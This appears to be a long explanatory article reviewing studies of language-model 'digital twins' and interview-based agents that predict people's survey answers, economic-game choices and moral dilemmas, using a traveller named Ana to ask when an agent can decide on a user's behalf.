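Few users would talk to an agent for two hours before it booked a flight. Park and colleagues tested how much of the interview the agents needed by deleting questions and answers at random. With GPT-4o, removing up to 60% barely changed normalised accuracy, and removing 80% lowered it from 0.81 to 0.79. With Opus 5.5, removing 80% lowered raw accuracy from 69.4% to 67.1%, and the agents kept about three quarters of their lead over predictions from demographics alone.

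This suggests that a short interview covering many subjects could do nearly as well as a long one, since random deletion leaves a few answers on most subjects. The first 24 minutes alone might not have been enough, because they consist largely of the person's life story and family.

Park and colleagues also replaced each transcript with a bullet-point summary, which kept the facts but removed the person's way of speaking. Accuracy with Opus 5.5 fell by less than a percentage point, to 68.7%, so the agents had evidently hardly relied on how people spoke. An agent could therefore keep a short list of facts about its user instead of a recording, and the user could read and correct the list.

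The study cannot show whether the follow-up questions helped, because nobody was assigned to hear only the 99 scripted questions. In a pilot with 35 interviews, Park and colleagues found that transcripts from the AI interviewer led to predictions as accurate as those from trained human interviewers, but the human interviewers could ask follow-ups too. The random deletions don't isolate the effect of follow-ups either, since they removed both scripted questions and follow-ups. Deleting only the follow-ups would give a first indication, although people might say more in reply to a scripted question if they knew that no follow-up was coming.

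### Access to the data

Other researchers can check only part of this. Park and colleagues have published their code and overall results, and academics can apply for participants' survey answers and the agents' predictions. They have not released the transcripts, because participants talked about illness, debt and arrests, and removing their names would not reliably hide who they were. Researchers must also apply to use the agents, and participants can see a log of what their own agent has been used for, according to *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025), an article for a general audience from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute.

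These are good reasons to restrict access, but the restrictions make errors harder for outsiders to find. Park and colleagues have since corrected several. The largest error affected the psychology experiments, which tested whether the agents as a group would show the same effects as the participants. Earlier results gave a correlation of 0.98 between simulated and real effects because one effect size was miscalculated. The corrected figure for GPT-4o is 0.68, which is very uncertain because it is based on only five experiments. When given the interviews, Opus 5.5 reached 0.91 but typically exaggerated the effects about fivefold.

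Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth holds equity in it. They say they collected the data and ran the first analyses before the company existed, and made the revisions afterwards. Those revisions nonetheless include several results that make the original claim look weaker, such as the majority baseline and the finding that surveys do as well as interviews.

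### Choices with money at stake

Participants' choices in the economic games could affect their pay. In one game, they divided $5 between themselves and a stranger. In another, they had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger, who received three times the amount and decided how much to return. In the others, they decided how much to return when they were the recipient, whether to contribute to a shared fund, and whether to cooperate when they could earn more by not cooperating.

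Interviews hardly helped predict these choices. On a scale where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is the largest possible error, Opus 5.5 was off by 0.28 on average with the interview and 0.27 with demographic facts, which was not a statistically significant difference. Predicting the average choice for every person also gave an error of 0.28. With GPT-4o, interviews did slightly better than demographics but no better than the paragraph people had written about themselves.

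People's choices in the games were not very stable, so no agent could have predicted them closely. When participants played again two weeks later, they made the same choice only about half the time. Across people, the correlation between first and second choices in a game averaged 0.44. The average correlation between predicted and actual choices was 0.11 for predictions from interviews and 0.04 for predictions from demographics. The interviews therefore helped a little in predicting who would be generous, but far less than people's own earlier choices did.

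Opus 5.5 found some basis in the transcripts for inferring a participant's choice in only 5.5% of cases. Without such a basis, the agents tended to choose what the model would choose by default. In the trust game, the model sent half of the money when it had no facts about a person. The agents with interviews also sent about half on average, while participants sent 68%. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's values without showing how those values affect their decisions when money is involved. They propose adding records of what people actually do.

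Ana's agent would face a similar problem. From a two-hour interview it might learn that she has a bad knee, worries about money and doesn't trust large companies. These facts are relevant to which flight she would choose, but the agent could not tell from them whether she would pay $120 more for the nonstop. The GSS questions do not test this kind of judgment, and the games test it only with small sums and strangers.

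The agents in this study also never chose anything on a participant's behalf. Participants did not see the predictions, so nobody knows which errors they would have minded or whether they would have wanted an agent to act on the correct predictions. To find out, researchers could give each participant a budget, have an agent spend it after the interview, and let the participant keep or exchange what it bought.

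## Twins built from 500 survey answers

Other researchers can't rebuild the interview agents without the private transcripts, but anyone can build twins from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset that researchers at Columbia University collected in early 2025. Toubia and colleagues had 2,058 American adults answer 500 questions in four rounds, which took about two and a half hours in total:

| Kind of question | Number | Example |
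|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 14 | Age, income, party |
| Personality | 279 | Whether the person is talkative |
| Cognitive ability | 85 | Numeracy, financial literacy |
| Economic preferences | 34 | How much money to share with a stranger |
| Experiments on judgment and choice | 48 | Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem |
| Prices | 40 | Whether to buy a detergent for $5.98 |

Participants answered the 88 questions in the last two rows twice, usually about four weeks apart. To build a twin, Toubia and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini a person's answers to the other questions and had it predict those 88. On the distance measure, the twins scored 71.7% and people's second answers scored 81.7% against their first, so the twins' normalised accuracy was 88%. Random answers scored 59.2%. The choice of model, format and instructions mattered little, as twelve versions of the twins all scored between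 67.9% and 71.9%.

Like the 85% from the interview study, the 88% looks less impressive next to a better baseline. Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the scoring and predicted each participant's answers using the average of the other participants' answers. This scored 75.6%, compared with 72.7% for the twins. The baseline's normalised accuracy would therefore be about 93%, even though it uses no information about the individual.

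### The same people in 19 new studies

Many of the 88 questions came from famous experiments that GPT-4.1-mini had probably encountered in training. To test the twins on less familiar questions, Peng and colleagues invited the same participants back for 19 new studies between April and June 2025. In total, 1,784 people took part in at least one study. The topics included luxury goods, online privacy, misinformation and the use of algorithms in hiring. The researchers preregistered all 164 outcomes by publishing a list of them before collecting the data. They released the results later in 2025 and revised them in 2026.

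Each twin was GPT-4.1 with all of a person's earlier answers in its prompt, about 128,000 characters of text. Peng and colleagues compared the twins with the same model given less information, and with random answers:

| What the model had | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
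| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The difference in accuracy between the full twins and those with only demographic facts was small enough to be due to chance. Even with no information about the participants, the model reached a correlation of 0.080 because some studies showed different participants different versions of a question, and the model's answers changed with the version much as people's did. This probably also explains some of the 0.197 correlation.

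Correlation can rise while accuracy barely moves because a weak correlation removes very little error. Suppose a set of predictions has correlation r with people's answers and is otherwise as well adjusted as it could be. The typical error is then

typical error = spread of people's answers × √(1 − r²)

The square root of 1 − r² is 0.989 for twins built from demographic facts (r = 0.145) and 0.980 for twins built from the full set of answers (r = 0.197). Using the full set therefore reduces the typical error by about 1%. The average error was about 0.25, so accuracy should rise by 0.002 to 0.003, which is close to what Peng and colleagues found.

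When the correlation rises a lot, accuracy visibly improves. For one study's question about how much people felt a lack of control, the full set of answers raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 and accuracy from 0.892 to 0.907. The accuracy gain is still only 0.015, although it removes 14% of the remaining error.

A correlation of 0.197 isn't very useful for ranking people either. If answers roughly follow a bell curve, predictions with that correlation put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With a correlation of 0.555, they do so about 69% of the time.

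### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then described five patterns in the twins' errors. They had not preregistered these analyses, so the patterns are best read as hypotheses to test in other data.

Insufficient individuation means that twins resemble each other too much. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In one study, nearly every twin answered that their father had finished only high school. On a scale where 1 is the full range of possible answers, a twin's answer was on average 0.252 away from the person's and only 0.175 away from the answer the model gave with no information about the person. Twins could not match people exactly, because people's own repeated answers in Twin-2K-500 differed by about 0.18. But the lack of variation shows that the model's default answer strongly influenced the twins' answers.

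Twins stereotype when they rely too heavily on demographic facts. The full twins' answers differed by only 0.132 from those of twins given only demographics. This is weak evidence of stereotyping on its own, since two copies of one model with overlapping information would give similar answers anyway. A study of fees and surcharges provides more direct evidence. Liberals supported price regulation more than conservatives did, among both people and twins, but the twins of liberal participants supported it more strongly than the participants themselves did.

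Representation bias means that twins are more accurate for some groups than for others. Peng and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict a twin's accuracy from the person's demographics. It predicted higher accuracy for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Peng and colleagues suggest that the text used to train language models over-represents some groups. A simpler explanation for political moderates may be that they choose more answers near the middle of the scale, where a cautious prediction is never far off.

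Ideological bias means that twins' opinions lean in a consistent direction. In the Twin-2K-500 data, about 45% of people supported increasing deportations, while 74.1% of twins opposed it. In the new studies, twins were more willing than people to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare, more trusting of others, and less bothered by targeted advertising and hiring algorithms. People rated an idea as less creative if they were told it came from an AI, while twins did so if they were told it came from a human.

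Hyper-rationality means that twins' answers show more knowledge and better reasoning than people's. Toubia and colleagues showed a high or low number as an anchor before asking how many African countries are in the United Nations. The anchor shifted people's guesses but not the twins', because 98.8% of the twins gave the correct answer, 54. In another question, a vaccine prevents a flu that kills 10% of patients, but the vaccine kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of twins. Toubia and colleagues suggest that twins may also trust doctors more than people do.

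Some of these errors matter much more than others for an agent. If Ana does not know about a baggage fee, she would not want her agent to copy her ignorance. But someone who refuses the vaccine may feel strongly that being killed by a treatment is worse than being killed by a disease, and an agent that assumed the refusal was a miscalculation would override that preference.

Twins can also reproduce published psychology findings instead of the person's own behavior. Peng and colleagues tested for the default effect, a tendency to keep whichever option applies if one does nothing, using a well-known question about organ donation and a less familiar one about green energy. People showed the effect only for green energy, while twins showed it only for organ donation. In a study of misinformation with 1,003 participants, a reminder to think about accuracy did not make people any better at choosing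 true headlines over false ones to share, but it did improve the twins' choices, as earlier research would have predicted. An agent therefore can't use a twin to find out whether Ana's preference would survive a change of wording, because the twin may respond as the literature predicts rather than as Ana would.

These errors are hard to foresee. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly academics, managers and students, to forecast the results of five of the experiments. The average forecast was consistent with the effect on people in all five, but with the effect on twins in only two.

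### Average answers and individual differences

Ahn and colleagues tested whether language models were also poor at telling individuals apart outside these studies. They analysed four datasets: Twin-2K-500, the mega-study, a survey from the 2016 American election and a collection of 210 social science experiments. In all four, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model's predictions, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The squared correlation between people's predicted and actual differences from the average ranged from 1.8% for the experiments to 10.8% for the election survey.

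Low figures like these might just mean that the differences between people are mostly noise. The repeated questions in Twin-2K-500 suggest otherwise. Ahn and colleagues estimate that 61.2% of the variation around the average was stable from one occasion to the next:

| Source of the difference from the average answer | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| The person's view on this particular question | 54.8% |
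| The person's general tendency to answer high or low | 6.4% |
| Noise | 38.8% |

The twins recovered about a tenth of the first part, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of it. To learn whether Ana would pay for legroom, an agent would likely find out far more by asking her once than by building a twin from hundreds of her answers about other things.

The extra answers improved the twins' predictions. In the mega-study, the squared correlation was 0.10% when the model had no information, 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with all the information. Shuffling the predictions among participants reduced the correlation to almost zero, so the predictions reflected information specific to each person.

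The poor results may arise because a person's earlier answers lack the relevant information, or because language models fail to use it. Both seem to be partly true. Ahn and colleagues trained an ordinary regression to predict each answer from the same records, and it explained 9.0% of the differences in the mega-study and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, compared with 4.4% and 5.3% for the twins. The regression had the advantage of also learning from other participants' answers to the question it was predicting. Peng and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a different statistical method. Its correlation stayed below 0.29 even after training on 650 participants, and much of what people answered may therefore be unpredictable from these records by any method. The twins matched this method when it was trained on about 180 participants, although they hadn't seen anyone's answers to the new questions.

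### Panel surveys from Germany and the Netherlands

Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people using 2023 data from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has interviewed the same households since 1984. Each twin used up to 766 of a person's answers to predict their answers to 183 held-out questions. The best accuracy was 0.788. The best correlation was 0.590, three times the mega-study's average. The twins ran on small open models that fit on a single graphics card, so the improvement did not come from a more powerful model.

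Kinzinger and Hartmann argue that the panel's questions reveal more about individuals than the personality tests in Twin-2K-500. The questions the twins had to answer were probably easier too. Kinzinger and Hartmann drew these test questions at random from the same survey and removed near-duplicates from the information given to the twins, but closely related questions could have remained. Most of the test questions were about matters such as work, income, housing and migration, and only seven were about attitudes, values or personality. With demographic facts alone, the correlation was between 0.25 and 0.36, higher than the full twins achieved in the mega-study. The panel includes many recent refugees and migrants, whose circumstances a model can often infer from basic facts.

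A Dutch panel provides a stricter test, because models had to predict answers given after the data they received. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, gave models 34 background facts about each person and their survey answers from before 2023, then had them predict that person's answers from 2023 onwards. On the survey's recurring questions, GPT-5.4 exactly matched 47.8% of answers with no information about the person, 50.7% with background facts, and 53.1% with a summary of earlier answers plus the most relevant ones in full.

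| Study | Scoring | No information | Demographics | Most individual data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | Distance | 0.734 | 0.746 | 0.748 |
| Kinzinger and Hartmann, Qwen 3 | Distance, or exact match for unordered options | about 0.65 | 0.706 | 0.762 |
| Jia and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | Exact match | 0.478 | 0.507 | 0.531 |

The rows are scored differently, so their levels can't be compared. In both panels, individual data gave better results than demographics, but the gain was modest in the Dutch panel, where the questions covered more opinions and self-descriptions.

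The panels also suggest that underdispersion is probably not a general distortion. In the German data, Qwen 3's answers varied almost exactly as much as people's, and Ministral 3's varied slightly more. Only Gemma 4's varied less, at 88% of the human spread. As for representation bias, Jia and colleagues found no large differences in accuracy by gender, age or type of household. Peng and colleagues reported a bias for other characteristics, so both results may be right.

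Jia and colleagues found much larger differences between kinds of answers. The models did best on questions that most people answer the same way and on people who give common answers, and worst on divisive questions and people with unusual views. When the researchers grouped people by their actual answers and again by the predicted ones, the two groupings had almost nothing in common. The models were better at estimating how many people would choose each option than at predicting which people would choose it.

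Models show the same weakness on personality questionnaires when people have extreme scores. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, had four models read a person's Facebook posts and fill in a 60-item questionnaire as that person. The models were not consistently more accurate with the posts than with no text, and longer extracts did not systematically reduce the error. They did best on people with middling scores. For people with very high or low scores, they often gave answers near the middle, or did well at one end of a trait and badly at the other.

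In a further test, Di Cursi and colleagues gave the models a person's actual personality scores instead of the posts. GPT-4 could then answer much as someone with those scores would, most clearly for extraversion and neuroticism. This suggests that GPT-4 had more trouble judging personality from posts than answering consistently with a known personality. The models in this study, which also included Llama 3.1, are several generations old, and newer ones may infer more about people from the same posts.

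### Where individual data help

Individual data help most when they closely relate to the question the model has to answer. In Twin-2K-500, Ahn and colleagues found that the twins did far better on ten questions about support for government policies than on most others. People's stable views on particular questions made up about half of the variation in answers, both for the policy questions and for 29 questions on other subjects. The twins recovered 13.4 percentage points of that variation for the policy questions and 0.4 points for the others. The twins had each person's party and ideology, which are directly relevant to policies but not to most of the other experiments.

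The question about deportations was one of these ten. Twins can therefore be relatively good at ranking people by how much they support a policy and still be badly wrong about how many people support it.

Across the mega-study, however, Peng and colleagues found lower correlations for political outcomes than for others. One of the political studies asked what people thought of someone who donates to both parties. A person's own party does little to predict their opinion of such a donor, and the twins' answers were more forgiving than people's.

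Related answers also helped with retirement saving. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) used a European survey of people over 50 to compare agents given seven demographic facts with agents also given about 175 of the person's survey answers on health, work and finances. With demographics alone, the agents gave too many average answers to opinion questions and too many correct answers to financial knowledge questions. Adding the survey answers reduced both problems but didn't eliminate them. More information about a person can therefore make a model less hyper-rational, at least when that information indicates what the person does and doesn't know.

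Garzón and colleagues also tried to reproduce an earlier American finding that financial knowledge, risk tolerance and a habit of thinking about the future affect retirement saving both separately and in combination. Both kinds of agent reproduced the separate effects. Only the agents with survey answers showed any combined effects, and some of those effects had the wrong size or direction.

Individual data matter most for questions on which a person departs from the usual answer. Kinzinger and Hartmann divided their questions into three groups by how well a model did with no information about the person. Giving the model the person's full set of answers, rather than just demographics, raised accuracy by 8.6 points for the hardest group and 2.2 points for the easiest.

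Kinzinger and Hartmann detected no difference between starting with the questions that divided people most and picking questions at random. Jia and colleagues picked the questions most relevant to the one at hand, which Kinzinger and Hartmann did not try, and this raised exact matches by about one percentage point over a summary alone.

The form of the data can also affect accuracy. In the German study, every model was more accurate with the original questions and answers than with a written summary of them, by up to 9.8 points. One participant had chosen "does not apply at all", the lowest of six options, for a statement about getting annoyed when others took her attention away. The summary recorded only that she does not get annoyed, which would also have fitted a milder answer. Summaries reduced accuracy only slightly in the mega-study and in Park and colleagues' interviews, where the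 models were larger. It is still safer for an agent to keep Ana's exact words about important preferences, since "I'd rather not" and "never" can lead to different bookings.

### Newer models and fine-tuning

Switching to another model has not closed the gap. Peng and colleagues repeated the mega-study with GPT-5, DeepSeek and two versions of Gemini, including Gemini 3 Pro, and none did significantly better than GPT-4.1. The best result came from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, which raised the correlation to 0.232. Jia and colleagues also found that the choice of model among GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 mattered less than the information it had.

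Stronger models have come out since, but nobody has yet published a test of the newest ones on the mega-study's questions. In Park and colleagues' study, switching from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5 improved predictions about as much when the models had only demographic facts as when they had interviews.

Letting a model reason before it answers may help it tell people apart. In the German study, reasoning raised the average correlation by 0.073 for Qwen 3 and 0.036 for Gemma 4, but did not raise it for Ministral 3. It hardly changed accuracy, and it made Qwen 3 take 21 times as long.

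Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on specific data, can make twins less alike but also less accurate. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Twin-2K-500 answers and ran it on the new studies. According to Ahn and colleagues, this raised the typical spread of its answers from 63% of the human spread to 93%. But the model recovered less than half as much of people's views on particular questions as before, and the typical error in its estimates of the average answer rose from 8.6 to 20.3 points out of 100. The fine-tuned twins differed from each other about as much as people do, but often in the wrong ways, so checking only the spread would have made fine-tuning look successful.

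In a larger effort, other researchers fine-tuned a model called Socrates on 170 social science experiments, with mixed results. One version explained 7.6% of the differences between people in those experiments, but only 0.7% in 40 experiments it had not trained on. GPT-4o-mini, without this fine-tuning, explained 1.8% in the same 40. A second version of Socrates, trained by a different method, only matched GPT-4o-mini.

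Fine-tuning may therefore be useful to a company that has already asked thousands of customers the question it wants to predict. It helps an agent much less with a decision that nobody has asked about. If Ana's flight is cancelled and she has to choose between a refund and a later flight, the agent can use a twin's prediction to decide which option to show her first, but it should still ask her which she wants.

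## One-hour interviews tested on 25 dilemmas

The twins and interview agents mostly had to predict people's opinions, habits and circumstances. An agent will also face choices where two things its user cares about conflict. Suppose Ana and a colleague are stuck at an airport, and one seat is left on an earlier flight. Whether her agent should book it depends on how she weighs saving time against leaving him behind. Su, Liu and Jingyu Hu tested whether an interview about a person's values and how they make decisions helps a language model predict such choices. The 46 participants each had a one-hour interview and then answered 25 questions about invented dilemmas.

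### The interview and the dilemmas

A language model conducted the interviews. For each participant, it wrote one open-ended question on each of ten subjects, such as fears, stress and personal boundaries. Three of the subjects were directly about decisions: competing priorities, how the person makes decisions, and how they handle conflicts between values. After reading the answers, the model asked a few follow-up questions about whatever seemed unclear or distinctive, then summarised the participant's personality.

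Seventeen of the 25 questions were multiple choice, seven used a rating scale, and one required a ranking. One question was how participants would respond to a friend who keeps cancelling plans. Some people would try to repair the friendship, while others would pull back or set a boundary. Another question described a legal case with too little evidence against a suspect, and one option was to release the suspect and keep investigating.

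GPT-5 then predicted each participant's answers from different parts of the interview. Su and Liu compared these predictions with those the same model made with no information about the participant, and with the answer most other participants gave. They repeated most of the test with DeepSeek-V4 Pro.

| Basis for the prediction | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| The full transcript | 40.0% | 35.7% |
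| The ten core answers | 39.5% | 35.0% |
| The personality summary | 38.8% | not tested |
| No information about the person | 39.2% | 37.2% |
| The majority answer (no model) | 40.7% | 40.7% |

With GPT-5, no version of the interview was reliably better than either baseline. DeepSeek-V4 Pro with the full transcript did significantly worse than the majority answer.

The study took place in two rounds. Among the first 20 participants, the full transcript beat the majority answer by four points but lost to the model with no information. Among the next 26, it beat the model with no information by almost four points but lost to the majority answer. The study needed both baselines because the interview would have looked mildly useful in either round if the transcript had been compared only with the baseline it beat.

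On the rating scales, GPT-5 made large errors more often when it had the transcript. It came within one point of the person's answer 81% of the time with no information and 68% of the time with the full transcript. It may have given safer answers near the middle of the scale when it knew nothing about the person.

### Follow-up questions

The 26 participants in the second round answered both adaptive follow-up questions and a fixed set, so Su and Liu could compare the two for the same people. Accuracy was 40.2% with the adaptive questions and 39.4% with the fixed ones. Predictions were more accurate with the adaptive questions for 12 participants and with the fixed questions for 14.

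GPT-5 predicted multiple-choice answers more accurately when it cited a follow-up answer, but it tended to cite follow-ups on questions that were easier anyway. Its predictions were right 44.5% of the time when it cited a follow-up answer and 39.7% when it cited only core answers. The majority answer, which does not depend on the interview, was right in 47.5% of the first set of cases and 40.2% of the second. An early version of the study, with 20 participants, interpreted a similar gap in accuracy as a selective benefit of follow-up questions.

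DeepSeek-V4 Pro gained about four points from the follow-ups when it cited them but lost about three points in the other cases, so overall the follow-ups made almost no difference.

### Two audits of the transcripts

A prediction can fail because the interview missed something or because the model misused what was there. To find out which, Su and Liu had Claude Opus 5.5 audit GPT-5's 453 wrong answers to the multiple-choice questions. In this informed audit, the auditor knew what the person had chosen:

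1. It looked in the transcript for anything that favoured the person's choice over the other options.
2. If it found nothing, it attributed the error to a gap in the interview.
3. If it found something, it decided whether GPT-5 had overlooked that evidence, failed to combine it with other evidence, or drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

The auditor attributed 85% of the errors to gaps in the interview. A second auditor, from a different model family, attributed 90.5% of them to such gaps.

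In 31 cases, the first auditor found that GPT-5 had reasoned badly from the evidence it had. The model tended to assume that people follow procedure, keep the peace and try to meet every obligation. It predicted that participants would talk things through with the unreliable friend, when some preferred to withdraw, and that they would release the suspect, when some preferred a more cautious response.

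In the informed audit, knowing what the person chose can affect how an auditor reads the transcript, so a vague remark may look like evidence for that choice. The audit also cannot distinguish a transcript with no evidence about a dilemma from one that points to the wrong option, because neither contains evidence for the person's choice.

Su and Liu therefore ran a blind audit. Opus 5.5 read each transcript and the 17 multiple-choice questions without seeing the person's answers. For each of the 782 person-question pairs, it judged whether the transcript contained relevant evidence, how strong that evidence was, and which option the evidence favoured. When Opus 5.5 accidentally saw one participant's answers, the researchers discarded its work on that person and started again.

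| Most relevant evidence in the transcript | Cases | GPT-5's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 378 | 41.0% |
| An indirect sign of the person's disposition | 287 | 42.2% |
| A value or habit that clearly applied | 108 | 45.4% |
| An explicit statement about that kind of situation | 9 | 44.4% |

The auditor found relevant evidence in the transcript in 52% of cases, but the option that evidence favoured was the person's own choice in only 35% of those. Ignoring the transcript and choosing the most popular option would have been right in 48% of the same cases.

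This explains how transcripts could contain relevant evidence about half the time but lack evidence for the right answer in most of the errors. Suppose a participant says in the interview that she is loyal and dislikes confrontation. A reader might expect her to be patient with the friend who cancels, but she chooses to stop making plans with him. Her remark is relevant but doesn't show when she would lose patience. Explicit statements about the kind of situation in the dilemma would have been more useful, but the auditor found them in only nine of the 782 cases.

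### Traits and decision policies

Su and Liu conclude that interviews of this kind elicit traits but not decision policies. A trait is a general tendency, such as being outgoing or conscientious. A decision policy is how someone chooses in a particular kind of situation, including which of their values gives way when two conflict. An interviewer might learn that Ana is loyal and hates wasting time without learning which would prevail when she decides whether to leave her colleague at the airport.

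The evidence about traits comes from the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), a questionnaire that sorts people into 16 personality types. GPT-5 predicted the two most likely types for each participant, and Su and Liu counted a success if either matched the type the participant reported. GPT-5 succeeded for 15 of the 46 participants (32.6%) when given the core answers, and for 25 (54.3%) when also given the answers to the adaptive follow-ups. The same follow-ups raised accuracy on the dilemmas by half a percentage point.

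So the follow-ups contained information about the participants that GPT-5 could use. In the second round, the adaptive questions also helped more than the fixed ones, with 17 successes out of 26 compared with 12.

But the evidence that interviews reveal traits in general is weaker. The participants also took a questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits, and the follow-ups improved those predictions by only 1.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Su and Liu reduced each trait to "high" or "low", which may have hidden a small improvement. They also gave no baseline for the MBTI, such as always guessing the two most common types, so the MBTI result shows that follow-ups helped predict personality type, but not how much the whole interview revealed about it.

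The survey data that Ahn and colleagues analysed support a similar distinction. The digital twins recovered only about a tenth of people's stable views on particular questions, but about a third of their general tendency to give high or low ratings. Here too, the model learned more about what a person's answers had in common than about any one answer, although a habit of giving high ratings isn't a personality trait.

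### What the study can rule out

With 25 questions per participant, one more correct prediction for each would raise accuracy by four points. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on accuracy is −1.7 to +2.7 points for adding adaptive follow-ups to the core answers, and −2.4 to +4.1 points for the full transcript compared with no information. The study therefore rules out gains of more than about three points from the follow-ups and four from the whole interview, but smaller gains are possible. Park and colleagues' two-hour interviews improved predictions of attitudes by only four or five points over demographics, so a similar benefit here would have been hard to detect.

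The study also had only 46 participants, 36 of whom were in their twenties, and all lived in North America or China. Three had used a language model to rewrite or summarise their core answers, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions. The dilemmas were hypothetical, and people might choose differently if a real friendship were at stake.

The interview always came first, so it may have influenced the answers it was supposed to predict. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports that people judge moral dilemmas differently after thinking about their reasons. An hour of questions about values could have a similar effect. This might make people's answers more consistent with what they had just said, and so easier to predict.

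The two auditors agreed in 82% of cases on whether a transcript contained relevant evidence. When both found some, they agreed 84% of the time on which option it favoured. But both were language models, and they may share assumptions about what a remark implies. People checked some of GPT-5's own labels for where its evidence came from, but that is a much easier judgment than deciding what a life story implies about a dilemma.

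Su and Liu did not ask the 25 questions a second time, so it is unclear how much of each answer anyone could have predicted. Two other studies measured how often people change their answers to moral dilemmas. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about the same six dilemmas twice, about a week apart. In each dilemma, one person would have to die for five others to live. On a seven-point scale, 49% of ratings changed, but only 14% moved from one side of the midpoint to the other. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, had 404 people choose repeatedly between pairs of hypothetical patients who needed a kidney. People changed their answer to the same pair 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

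If Su and Liu's participants were about as consistent, a better predictor could have scored well above GPT-5's 40%. But one result suggests they may have been less consistent. The 25 questions included five pairs that raised closely related issues in different ways, with the options reordered or the statement reversed. Participants took the same position on both questions only 33% of the time, while GPT-5 did so 48% of the time with the transcript and 60% without it. Some participants may have had good reasons to answer differently, since the paired questions were not identical, but others may have had no settled policy for an interviewer to find.

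A retest would help measure how much room there was for improvement. It would not raise the interview's accuracy above that of the majority answer, because dividing both accuracies by the same consistency score doesn't change their order.

### Whether a stronger model would help

The informed audit suggests a rough limit on what better reasoning could achieve. GPT-5 got 329 of the 782 multiple-choice answers right, or 42%. If a stronger model corrected the roughly 68 errors for which the auditor found usable evidence and made no new ones, its accuracy would be 51%. By the second auditor's count, it would be about 48%.

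The blind audit partly tests whether a stronger model would do better with the same transcripts. Opus 5.5 is newer than GPT-5, but the options it judged best supported by the transcripts were usually not the ones people chose. However, its task was to say what the transcript supported, so it might have predicted more answers correctly if it had also used its general knowledge of how people respond to such dilemmas.

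Such knowledge would make a stronger model more accurate even without a transcript, as seems to have happened in Park and colleagues' study, but the interview could remain just as uninformative.

Transcripts may also contain patterns that no auditor would recognise as evidence. For example, people who describe their work in a certain way might be stricter with unreliable friends, even if they never mention friendship. A model could learn such a pattern from the interviews and answers of many other people. Ahn and colleagues found some support for this in survey data, where a regression trained on other participants' answers predicted better from the same records than the language models did. The 85% therefore measures how often a reader found no evidence, which does not prove that the information was missing. Testing for such patterns would require far more than 46 transcripts.

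Longer contact with a person may not be enough either. One researcher asked a general-purpose assistant with months of memories from their conversations to predict the researcher's answers to the 25 dilemmas. It got 38.8% right, compared with 62.8% for GPT-5 with the interview and 50.0% for GPT-5 with no information. This test covered only one person, and the assistant had already seen some of the study's materials.

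### Questions closer to the decision

If the missing information is how someone resolves a conflict between values, an interviewer could ask about such conflicts directly. For example, they could ask "What did you do the last time a friend cancelled on you twice in a row?", which is about the same kind of situation as the dilemma, instead of "How do you handle boundaries in relationships?", which invites a general self-description. The interviewer could then change one detail at a time, such as how close the friend is or whether they apologised, to find out what would change the person's response.

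Keswani and colleagues ran a more systematic version of this. Each session had 60 comparisons between patients who differed in features such as how many children depended on them and how long they had been waiting for a kidney. A small model trained on one person's choices predicted that person's other choices with fewer errors than a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's combined choices. The two models were of different kinds, so personal data may not explain the whole difference in accuracy.

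Sixty comparisons about kidneys reveal little about a person's views on unreliable friends, and nobody would answer 60 questions for every kind of choice an agent might face. The predictions also became less accurate over time for people whose choices were unstable, so an agent would have to question those people again occasionally.

A few well-chosen cases may be enough for Ana. The agent could ask whether she would take the last seat on an earlier flight if it saved her one hour, and then five. It could also ask whether her answer would change if her colleague were new to the job and had never travelled alone. People often misjudge why they chose something, so her choices in these cases are likely to be more useful than her account of how loyal she is.

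### Checking back

Su and Liu advise against delegating value-laden decisions to an agent that relies on this kind of interview, and recommend that the agent ask the person first. An agent that settled all 25 dilemmas from the transcript would have contradicted the person's answer about 15 times. Asking takes the user's time, but even someone who changes their mind 20% of the time predicts their own choices far better than the agent does.

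An agent could instead ask only when its confidence is low, but confidence is a poor guide to whether it needs to ask. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) examined how often language models invent facts about users that the conversation does not support. The models that reported inventing the least tended to invent the most, with a correlation of −0.60, although the study covered too few models to estimate this precisely. Within a single model, confidence was moderately useful for identifying which claims were better supported. An agent could therefore use its confidence to choose which question to ask first, but not to decide that it can skip asking.

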